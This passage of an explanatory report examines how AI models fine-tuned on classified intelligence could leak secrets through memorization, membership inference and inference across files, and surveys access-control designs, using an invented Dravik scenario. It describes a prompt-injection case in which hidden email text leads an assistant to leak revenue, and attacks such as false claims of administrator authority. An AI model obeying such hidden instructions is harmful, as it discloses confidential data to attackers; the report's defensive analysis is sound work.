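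Their remedy is a matched baseline, the comparison behind the earlier figure of 24 percent. Given 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent. It did the same for 1.84 percent of 5,000 comparable passages written later, which is the test's false-positive rate. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

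An agency could run this comparison more cleanly than academics can, because it controls the training collection. It could set aside 999 reports at random, train on the rest, and then use the model to score every report, including those set aside. To hold false alarms to 1 percent, it would call a report memorized only if its score exceeded the tenth-highest score among the 999. A report that fell short might still be in the weights in a form this test doesn't detect.

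Cooper's solo paper shows how far off a result can be without such a control. It criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which fine-tuned three leading models on novels and reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of other books. That paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled matches from about a hundred times as much output as the book contained, and used prompts with detailed summaries of the target passages. It reported no control book. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of hundreds of words, as genuine but disputes the headline percentages.

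Cooper does agree that fine-tuning a model on new text can bring out text it memorized earlier. Rando and Tramèr had shown this in 2024 by fine-tuning ChatGPT and recovering parts of *New York Times* articles. At the Pentagon, anyone allowed to fine-tune the classified model further might therefore reach material that ordinary users can't. Cooper also co-wrote the book study, the near-verbatim study and *First Principles*, so their broad agreement on method is not independent confirmation.

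*First Principles* also distinguishes what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. Cooper and colleagues tested for memorization of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author to calibrate the test. By that test, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized 68.5 percent of the book, but only 12.3 percent could be extracted word for word with 95 percent certainty within 100,000 tries. Some of the remainder is too improbable to extract in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

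That gap matters most for people who hold the weights. With a copy of the text, they could confirm that the model had also memorized the other 56 percent, because computing a probability takes one pass through the model, however small the probability is. Someone who can only ask the model questions could expect to get the 12.3 percent at most.

### Telling whether a document was in the training set

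In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. Most methods check whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than a comparable model that wasn't trained on it. Researchers often summarize reliability as the chance that a random training document receives a higher membership score than a random document from outside the training data. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

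Attacks on models built from scratch have produced weak results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models to make one of the best known methods as strong as possible. Its score stayed below 0.7 against models of up to a billion weights trained once on a normal amount of data. Repetition helped the attacker, as training a smaller model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

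Fine-tuned models, the more likely case at the Pentagon, are much more exposed. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of the original model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on short Wikipedia texts, going through the set three times. Their method identified 66.3 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of texts not used in training. When they allowed only 0.1 percent to be wrongly flagged, it identified 14 percent of the training texts.

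Adapters made training passages harder to detect, but helped less in a larger model. On news articles, Ilić and colleagues detected 82.6 percent of GPT-2's training passages after full fine-tuning and 1.5 percent after training an adapter, again with 1 percent false alarms. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, they detected 99.0 and 17.6 percent. If that trend continues, an adapter on a much larger model would leave more training passages detectable than the GPT-2 result suggests.

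A correct "yes" gives the attacker no new text, but it can still do serious damage. If Dravik's security service finds that an American model's training data quoted the port engineer's phone calls, it learns that someone is listening to the phone, which is the compartmented fact in the invented report. The service could then change the phone, or keep it in use to feed the Americans false information.

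The strength of the "yes" would depend on how many documents the service tests. Suppose it has transcripts of 10,000 of its own officials' calls, and the training data quotes 40 of them, all from the engineer's phone. At the rates for GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the method would flag about 27 of the 40, along with about 100 calls that were never in the data, so about four in five flags would be wrong. But the false alarms would be spread across every phone in the collection, and chance alone would flag fewer than one call in 40, so 27 flags on the engineer's phone would be hard to explain as coincidence.

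This example favors the attacker. It assumes that a large model behaves like a small one and that the reports quote the calls at length, though an analyst might translate or summarize them instead. The service would also need token probabilities and the original model. Anyone can download the original if it is one of the open models that the Pentagon has cleared, so the service would then need only access to the fine-tuned version.

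A model that passes an extraction test may still reveal whether a passage was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect a training passage and how easily they could extract it. Average results can also hide high risks to individuals. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical-imaging models in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but worked almost perfectly for some patients.

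### From a famous book to a single cable

*Harry Potter* is a very poor stand-in for a diplomatic cable. Copies and quotations of it are all over the internet, so a model meets the same sentences many times in training, while a cable might appear only once. The Wikipedia results, with under 3 percent of passages extractable even by the broadest count, are a better guide to ordinary documents. A foreign agent who can only chat with the model and has no inside knowledge is unlikely to recover whole cables.

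The evidence is less reassuring for unusual details inside a document. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and patient cases. They tested the models' recall of private details only with prompts that did not contain them, so the models could not copy the answer. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples had a random four-digit number as the answer, which a model could learn only by memorizing it. The researchers stopped training when the model did best on unseen examples, a standard precaution, but it had still memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly.

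The ordinary examples made memorization worse. When the researchers trained a model on the 20 numbers alone, the precaution ended training after one pass, and the model memorized far less. In the mixed collection, the model was still learning useful patterns from the other 1,980 examples, so training continued, repeating the 20 numbers on each pass. An intelligence archive would pose the same problem, with a few source names among thousands of pages of routine reporting. The models were small, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size when the precaution ended training. This weakens the general rule that larger models memorize more, at least for fine-tuning stopped this way.

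A spy also needs much less text than a researcher does, and short secrets are easier to extract than long passages. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of 0.001, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average. At that same average, a three-token name would come out about two times in three. But short secrets are also harder to recognize. A name is too short to prove by itself that it came from the training data, since a model can invent a plausible engineer as easily as it can recall a real one.

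A list of suspects largely solves that problem. Identifying an eight-digit grid reference takes 26.6 bits, but identifying one of 200 port employees takes only 7.6. Suppose a name that appeared once in the training data left the same 4.5-bit trace as the single-appearance identifiers in Tan and colleagues' test. The model would then give that name about 23 times the probability it would have had without training. If the 200 employees were otherwise equally likely, the true one's chance would rise from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10. This estimate is rough because real names differ in how common they are and the experiment used random digits.

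A security service can act on a less certain extraction result than a researcher can publish, because it can check the answer by other means. No researcher would publish a claim of extraction with only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, but a security service could put the ten most likely employees under surveillance. The nine wrongly suspected would be in danger too.

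## Secrets a model can infer from what it was given

A model can combine training documents and state a conclusion that appears in none of them, which extraction alone could not recover. That conclusion may be more sensitive than anything in the files. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that future models might infer secrets such as a military strategy by combining data from different sources, but it left open how likely this was.

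### Three Secret files and a Top Secret conclusion

Suppose the United States has hidden a sensor near Dravik that picks up the vibration of passing trucks. Three sets of files bear on it, all of them Secret. Troop reports record where a missile truck was at certain times. The sensor's log records the strength of the vibration at those times, but not where the sensor is. The technical manual explains that a truck of this weight produces a reading of 3,600 from one kilometer away, and that the reading falls with the square of the distance. Therefore

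distance in kilometers = √(3,600 ÷ reading)

| Where the truck was (troop reports) | Reading (sensor log) | Distance from the sensor (manual's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| A crossroads | 144 | 5 km |
| A bridge 3 km east of the crossroads | 225 | 4 km |
| A quarry 4 km north of the crossroads | 400 | 3 km |

The only point that fits all three distances is 3 kilometers east and 4 kilometers north of the crossroads. Any map of Dravik shows that this is the courtyard of the naval headquarters. The sensor's position is Top Secret because it suggests that someone with access to the courtyard works for the United States. None of the files mentions the headquarters, so searching them for the word would find nothing.

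A model trained on all three sets could reach this conclusion by writing out the steps, as above, or it might give the answer at once without showing any steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a conclusion requires real reasoning but none of it appears in the text the model is working with. This reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer or earlier, during training, and in both cases a supervisor has no written steps to review.

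### Naming a hidden city from distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) provided the first strong evidence in *Connecting the Dots*, using a puzzle much like the one about the sensor. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not simply match them to memorized figures.

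No statement revealed which city was which. After fine-tuning, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also assigned a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about food.

Results on the other four tasks were uneven. After training on the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, the models could write down most of the functions but were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function to the result of another. On a logic puzzle with hidden zeros and ones, they gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent. They did poorly at identifying a pair of functions that the training data never named.

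In the last task, the models had to learn from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Their direct answers were unreliable, but the researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by comparing the probabilities that different fine-tuned models gave to the two answers. So access to a model's probabilities helps reveal secrets it inferred as well as those it memorized.

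Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models. They still thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer real secrets this way, since real secrets are more complicated and scattered among irrelevant documents. Few intelligence archives would contain 5,000 clean measurements of one hidden fact, although a sensor log might.

### Fewer hints and newer models

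Later experiments needed far fewer hints. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal details that matched a dictator's life. No single detail identified him, but the model began to answer as him. It had already learned a lot about him in its original training, so the result probably would not extend to someone obscure, such as a port engineer.

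A model can also learn a point of view that is not stated in its training data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on factually defensible economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same direction. A model trained on intelligence assessments might similarly reveal the analysts' unstated assumptions.

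Many intelligence puzzles depend on two or three facts, not on a pattern across thousands of documents. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts placed in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They did well when they could reason step by step in writing.

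One possible explanation is the order of a model's layers. A model runs through its layers once for each token, from first to last. If it stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, it identifies the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. But the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced them to store the facts in the right order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often identify the linking person correctly but then don't use the result in later layers.

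The models did succeed without written steps when both facts were in the same training document, or when they had learned one of them in their original training. The second exception matters for classified fine-tuning. If a secret report gives the sensor's coordinates, a model trained on it might name the naval headquarters without written steps, because the headquarters' location is public.

Newer models are much better at combining facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer Google model, answered 60 and 34 percent correctly. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's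 written reasoning and used a workaround, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

Smaller models still struggle with two-step questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models tested, with 8 billion weights, correctly answered about half of a set of these questions about birth years. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

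None of this shows that the strongest models can combine two newly learned secrets without writing out their reasoning. But they may not need to, because an analyst asking about the sensor would normally let the model reason in writing. Balesni and colleagues found that even 2024 models could combine separate facts that way.

### Classification by compilation

American rules already recognize that individually harmless facts can be secret when combined. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and isn't already revealed by the individual items. The order appears to still be in force, since no replacement has come to light and the Information Security Oversight Office has the order's implementing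 directive on the National Archives website.

The rule could apply even to the Pentagon's preliminary test on unclassified data. A model trained only on commercial satellite images might link a pattern of supply trucks at an American base to a submarine's departure two days later. Anyone can buy the images, but officials could classify the link between the trucks and the departure.

Section 1.7(e) covers items that are individually unclassified, but the three files are Secret, so the section does not quite fit the sensor at Dravik. NASA's version of the rule, *§ 1203.302*, explicitly defines a compilation as a collection of unclassified items. Officials can still classify the sensor's position as Top Secret under the order's ordinary standards, which depend on the damage disclosure would cause.

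The harder problem is recognizing such a conclusion when a model produces it. Under the order, people who summarize classified documents copy the documents' markings onto the summary. Software that did the same would mark the sensor's position Secret, one level too low, because no source is marked higher. If nobody has reached the model's conclusion before, no official can have classified it, because the order requires the classifying official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

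### Checking the answers

A post on a Canisius University blog argues that the Pentagon cannot solve this problem by checking answers in advance. In the post's example, ChatGPT received descriptions of two invented creatures, Omigars and Drevils, and a question that required using both descriptions. ChatGPT replied that Omigars might dislike the Drevils' barking, a conclusion that neither description stated.

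The author therefore reasons that someone would have to list and classify every answer a model could give, which is impossible because the possible answers are practically endless. There are also too few people to review the answers. Staff could use a Top Secret model to check a Secret one, but the first flagged answer would show that the Secret model contained Top Secret information. They would then have to take the Secret model offline and sanitize the machines.

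One objection is that human analysts combine sources too, and anyone with all three Dravik files could find the sensor with pencil and paper. The author agrees that the problem is old but replies that earlier inference software followed a limited set of rules that people had written and could check.

Need-to-know rules keep most analysts from reading all three files. An analyst who does can see that the conclusion drawn from them is more sensitive than the sources, and the executive order requires the analyst to protect it and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it. A model trained on the whole archive has no such limit on what it combines, and the person reading its answer may have seen none of the sources.

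Nobody can certify in advance that a model trained on Secret files will give only Secret answers, but reviewers need to check only the answers it actually gives, and software can hold back the doubtful ones. Taking the model offline would not solve the problem. If the Secret files imply the sensor's position, anyone with access to them could still work it out.

Reviewing answers one at a time would miss a user who spread the questions over several days, though. The user could ask for the truck's positions on Monday, the readings on Tuesday and the formula on Wednesday. Each answer would be correctly marked Secret, and the user could do the last step on paper. To catch this, reviewers would have to consider everything the user had asked, and two users could still get around that by sharing their answers.

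Reviewers who search a model's output for the secret itself can miss a leak. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word in the prompt and had them write stories. The word never appeared in the stories, yet a second model, given a word and two stories, could pick the story that matched the word up to 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. When told to hide the word, the models steered so far from it that the avoidance was detectable. The test covered secrets in a prompt, not in the weights. Because the second model had only two options, the leak revealed much less than disclosing a name would.

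### What deleting a name leaves behind

An agency that removes the most sensitive facts before training may not stop a model from inferring them. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, code numbers replaced names, which is a form of redaction, and the models recovered the missing names more than half the time.

The port engineer would be exposed in the same way, even if staff deleted his name from all forty reports. The reports would still show that the man on the phone works nights, repairs cranes and was away in the second week of April. If a quarter of the port's 200 employees work nights, a tenth repair cranes and a fifth were away that week, and these facts are independent, the expected number of employees who fit all three descriptions is 200 × ¼ × ⅒ × ⅕ = 1.

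*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures how much information survives redaction. It contains 514 texts, including 136 government emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. For example, if a text mentions that its author attended a meeting at a company, one statement might be that the author works there. Eleven models redacted the texts according to written security policies, and another model judged which statements a reader could still infer.

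Masking sensitive words removed only 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive statements, depending on the model. Rewriting the text worked better but destroyed much of the harmless content. The results for GPT-5-mini, which removed the most, show the trade-off:

| Method | Sensitive statements removed | Harmless statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| Rewriting once | 63.4% | 57.2% |
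| Rewriting twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger one might infer more from the redacted texts. The judge also processed each text separately, whereas a model trained on an archive could combine clues from many.

Deleting a whole document may not help if public knowledge can replace it. Without the sensor's manual, a user could still guess that the vibration weakens with the square of the distance. The three readings would then give distances in the ratio 5:4:3, and only one point on the map fits that ratio.

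Removing a fact from a trained model is difficult for the same reason. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites studies in which models could still infer erased facts from what remained, and proposes finding and removing the supporting facts as well. For the sensor, that would mean removing the truck's positions or the readings, which are probably what the analysts wanted the model to learn.

### The same files under retrieval

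Retrieval has the same weakness. If an analyst may open all three Dravik files, the software can put them all in one prompt. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine invented facts in a single prompt without writing out intermediate steps, although they had failed when they learned the same kind of facts from separate training documents. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar risk, that a chatbot can combine several medical records and reveal something that no single record contains.

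Systems that also search outside the protected network can leak information through their searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents, programs that read a company's private files and then look things up on the web. Someone who monitors the web queries may learn more from all of them together than from any one. If a military research agent read the Dravik files and then looked up the naval headquarters on a commercial map service, the query could reveal the sensor.

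Retrieval does give an agency more control over which documents a model uses together. The agency can stop the software from putting the sensor log and the manual in the same prompt, and a record of the retrieved passages shows reviewers what an answer was based on. Neither is possible once a model has been trained on both documents.

Training may also reveal patterns that retrieval would miss. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. They did not let it reason in writing, and a current model allowed to would probably do much better. Even then, retrieval software usually supplies only the passages most similar to the question, so a secret spread thinly over thousands of reports is more likely to come out of a model trained on all of them.

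## Sharing a model among people with different clearances

Aalok Mehta told O'Donnell that a model trained on human intelligence could reveal an operative's name to someone in a part of the Pentagon that isn't entitled to it. According to Engadget, public disclosure was not his main concern.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes a similar example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who covers Iraq has no reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If the agency trained a model on its whole archive, that analyst could ask it for the real names of every American source in an Asian country. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond says. He now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in warning against training. But Mehta, who comes from companies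 that train models, made much the same point.

Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." A model given less information can't do its job. Putting the model on a Top Secret network wouldn't solve this, because need-to-know rules and compartments still limit what people with a Top Secret clearance may see.

### Why a model has no file to check

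Retrieval software can check permissions each time a user asks a question because every file in the store has an access control list naming the people and groups who may open it. In the system German describes, neither the Iraq analyst's library nor the model's training data contains files about China, so the system has no material for answering a question about Chinese sources.

A trained model has no such list for a program to check. The changes that the Dravik report made to the model's weights overlap with those made by thousands of other reports.

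Checking the finished answer is less reliable. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that software scanning answers for sensitive content cannot tell whether an answer came from a document the user may not read. The words "Warehouse 14", for example, might come from a compartmented report or a public shipping notice.

### The strict rule and its price

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the problem. If a company fine-tunes a public model on a set of private documents, only people entitled to read every document in the set may use the resulting model.

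The rule works because a user who is already allowed to open every training document is also allowed to see anything the model reveals from those documents, however the user asks. It therefore requires no estimate of how much the model has memorized. It does not cover conclusions more sensitive than their sources, such as the position of the sensor at Dravik.

The paper contains no measurements of leakage. Its case against weaker defenses rests on earlier studies and on a worked example of an attack on an email assistant that uses retrieval. In the example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides text in the message, perhaps in white on a white background, instructing the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. The assistant finds $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May, which Alice sends without noticing anything wrong.

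The assistant had correctly checked that Alice could see the revenue, but it hadn't checked Bob. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore apply the rule to everyone in an exchange. Two officers could consult a fine-tuned model together only if both were entitled to see all its training data. If no such model existed, they would have to use a public one. Bhatt and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells a version of this approach as Copilot Tuning.

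Under the rule, each addition to the training data can reduce the number of people who may use the model. Suppose an intelligence unit has 1,000 analysts and 10,000 reports. Everyone may read 6,000 of the reports, 200 analysts may also read another 3,000, and 40 of those 200 may also read the last 1,000, which come from the phone tap.

| Training collection | Reports | Permitted users | Reports × users |
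|---|---|---|---|
| Reports open to everyone | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6,000,000 |
| The same, plus the restricted reports | 9,000 | 200 | 1,800,000 |
| All reports, including the phone tap | 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 |

When a customer doesn't specify who a model is for, Microsoft's method tries each distinct access list. For each one, it collects the documents that everyone on the list may open, then adds anyone else who may open all of them. It picks the combination for which the number of documents multiplied by the number of users is largest. Here it would choose the first row, a model with no restricted material. A customer can set a minimum number of documents, and with a minimum of 7,000 the method would choose the second row. The method might suit a company that wants a model for most of its staff, but an intelligence agency may care most about the reports the method leaves out.

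Permissions also change. If an analyst leaves the phone-tap compartment, the unit must cut off that analyst's access to the third model. If officials move even one report from the open collection into the compartment, 960 people lose the first model until someone retrains it without that report. Bhatt and colleagues leave it to future work to handle permission lists that change or contain mistakes.

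### One model for each group

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each group, using only documents that every member may read. As long as the access lists are right, this guarantees that a model can't reveal its training documents to a member who isn't cleared to read them. But people can belong to more than one group. With ten compartments, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of access, not counting access to none.

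Each compartment belongs to 512 of the 1,023 combinations, so engineers would have to train on every report 512 times and retrain 512 models to remove one. With 20 compartments, the number of combinations rises to 1,048,575. But an agency would need models only for the combinations that someone holds, which might be a few dozen. Training the adapters and keeping them current would be harder than storing them. At 40 million weights of two bytes each, 1,023 adapters would take up about 82 gigabytes.

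Each separate model also learns from less data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured the resulting loss in quality by fine-tuning a model of 117 million weights on film reviews and recipes, treating each of 50 films and each of ten kinds of dish as a separate access level. It measured quality by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. One model trained on everything had a perplexity of 15.6 on recipes and 41.6 on reviews, compared with 27.9 and 54.2 for separate models.

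The gap would probably be narrower for a current commercial model, which can write a competent report without any fine-tuning. Segal and colleagues used a 2018 model that had been pretrained only on books.

### One adapter for each compartment

Adapters can avoid the need to train a separate model for every combination of compartments. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) trained one adapter on each separately guarded body of data. Ordinary access-control software checks each user's permissions and attaches only the matching adapters, so ten adapters cover all 1,023 combinations of ten compartments. Most of the team worked at MIT, one of the two lead authors belonged to the US Space Force, and several military agencies funded the work.

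For each new token, the system runs the model once with each of the user's adapters, and each run scores every possible next token. The system keeps each token's highest score across the adapters and uses those scores to pick the next token. This method assumes that usually only one compartment is relevant at any point in an answer, and that its adapter will produce much more confident scores than the others. An officer with access to ten compartments would need ten runs per token.

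The guarantee is as strong as with separate models. No prompt can extract another compartment's data, because the weights a user can reach were never trained on it.

The usefulness of the combined adapters is much less certain. Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested them on three invented databases, using the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The model had to turn English questions into database queries. They counted the edits needed to correct each query and divided by the size of the correct one, so a perfect query scores 0. The combined adapters scored 0.0 to 0.1 on questions about one database and 0.2 to 0.4 on questions that required two or three. Over all questions, the new method averaged 0.21, compared with 0.78 and 1.88 for two earlier methods of combining adapters.

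A database query with a few errors usually returns the wrong answer, and the paper doesn't report how often the combined adapters got the answer right. It does report that a single model trained on all three databases together, with no security, correctly answered 98 to 100 percent of the questions about single databases but less than 2 percent of those that spanned databases. Only a model that was also trained on questions spanning databases did well on them. So SecureLLM doesn't show that an officer admitted to two compartments could get a sound answer based on both, though the need for such answers may be the reason for admitting that officer to both. A stronger model would probably do better, particularly if it could reason in writing.

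Alabdulkareem and colleagues also briefly mention that one compartment of intelligence files may deliberately contradict another to protect a secret. Suppose one file gives a cover story for the port engineer's payments and another gives the true reason. An officer cleared for both would get the version whose adapter gave it the higher confidence score. The researchers suggest giving the more secret compartment extra weight, but they did not test this.

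Other teams have built on the same idea. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which assigns adapters to access levels, and PermissionedLLMs, which assigns them to groups of records that require the same credentials. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key in the prompt determines which adapter answers. The paper acknowledges that the key does not control what that adapter has learned. It also leaves protecting the routing step against determined attackers to future work, which is a reason to let software outside the model choose the adapter.

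### Two models that check each other

Segal and colleagues designed DOMBA to use all the data without letting one group's secrets reach another. It randomly divides the access levels into two halves and trains one model on the data from each half. As the system writes an answer, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, and the system keeps its own probability close to the smaller of the two.

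Suppose the text so far is "six launchers are in Warehouse". The model trained on the Dravik report gives "14" a probability of 0.6, and the other model gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.3, so the combined model would reveal the secret almost a third of the time. After adjusting for how concentrated each model's predictions are, DOMBA starts from the smaller probability for each possible next word and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Both models have learned grammar and the usual format of a report, so words that fit those patterns remain likely.

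Blocking a secret for every user would also keep it from people entitled to see it. For each access level, engineers therefore copy the model that wasn't trained on that level's documents and fine-tune the copy on them. Users authorized for that level get a pair of models that have both learned its material.

The guarantee is a limit on exposure, which here means the number of times more probable the combined system makes a token, relative to other tokens, than one of the two models does. (This differs from the exposure in bits that Carlini and colleagues defined.) If the system uses the smaller value, then

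exposure ≤ √*D*

where *D* is the average factor by which the two models disagree about tokens at that point in the text. If they disagree by a factor of 4 on average, no token's exposure can be above 2. Segal and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the two models could guarantee a lower limit. In their tests, the highest exposure was 4.69 for their methods and about 13 billion for an ordinary average.

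To look for leaks more directly, they planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each level's data and scored how strongly the models preferred it to other phrases. A score near 1 means no sign of memorization. They also tested how well an attacker could tell a real cast member or secret ingredient from a false one. On that test, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| System | Perplexity on permitted text (recipes / reviews) | Planted phrase (recipes / reviews) | Telling real from false (recipes / reviews) |
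|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 14.5 / 28.0 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 0.54 / 0.62 |

DOMBA recovered nearly all the quality that separate models lost, and it leaked far less than the shared model. But 0.62 is still better than chance, so DOMBA did leak some information about the films' casts.

The design fails if both halves contain the same secret, because both models then give it a high probability. If two compartments hold reports from the port engineer's phone, a random division puts them in different halves about half the time. Engineers can keep those compartments together, but a satellite program might link the second compartment to a third, and another source might link the third to a fourth. If such links connect all ten compartments, no safe division exists. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can find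 a safe division because their documents cover varied topics. That seems less likely in intelligence, where one good source can feed many reports. Segal and colleagues also did not test users with access to several levels, such as an officer in more than one compartment.

### Training a model to withhold

Another approach trains one model on everything and teaches it to refuse some users. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a secret key of ten random tokens, and trained the model to answer protected questions when the key was present and refuse them when it was absent. An authorized user's software adds the key to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's question.

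The tests used three open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and covered medical questions and the lives of invented authors. The models answered protected questions about as well as models with ordinary fine-tuning when given the right key, but refused all of them when given wrong keys of 5, 10 or 20 tokens.

The results without the key were less reassuring. In the test on invented authors, the published precision and recall imply that the three models answered about 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 protected questions, so the worst answered about one in six. Overall accuracy was still 95 to 98 percent because most of the test consisted of questions the models were supposed to answer.

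Everyone with access shares the same key, which is set during training, so replacing a leaked key means training the model again. The key also allows only two levels of access, too few to represent even two separate compartments.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that name the user's permissions. Software puts the labels in the system prompt. Before it answers, the model has to write out which permission the question requires, which permission the user has, and whether they match. If they don't, it refuses.

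They tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, with a separate permission for each field. For comparison, they rebuilt SudoLM to use the same labels. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have refused, without any attempt to trick it:

| Model | SudoLM, wrong permission | SudoLM, no permission | Written check, wrong permission | Written check, no permission |
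|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 100% | 3.7% | 0.14% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 78.6% | 9.3% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 98.5% | 17.8% | 0% | 0% |

The rebuilt SudoLM mostly refused people who had no permission but answered people who had the wrong permission. Raymond's Iraq analyst, who has a valid clearance for something else, is in the second group. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SudoLM was designed for a single secret key, but it shows that a method that works for two levels of access can fail completely with several.

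Li and colleagues then tried eight kinds of attack, including false claims of authority and prompts that another model had improved by trial and error. The written check failed at most 0.27 percent of the time when the user had the wrong permission. When the user had no permission, the smallest model answered up to 9.1 percent of the time. Accuracy for authorized users was usually a few percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and in one case ten points lower.

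The check depends on the model recognizing which permission a question requires. That is easy for a chemistry question but harder for one about night-shift crane repairs at Dravik, which could identify the engineer even though it mentions nothing secret.

### Steering the model as it answers

Two further methods from 2026 change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and leave its weights unchanged. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when the system prompt describes different permissions, the activations shift in consistent directions. In a model that uses 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, 13 directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. PERMIT learns a small correction along such directions for each permission level and applies it while the model writes.

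Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on medical records, with four permission levels for each of four jobs. Without any controls, two open models disclosed restricted details in about 97 percent of cases. Written rules in the system prompt cut this to 9 percent for one model and 42 percent for the other, while PERMIT cut it to 0 and 2.5 percent. In a test on one model, prompts told it to pretend that the user was an administrator. The model leaked restricted details 1 percent of the time with PERMIT and 14 percent with written rules. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls, not a replacement.

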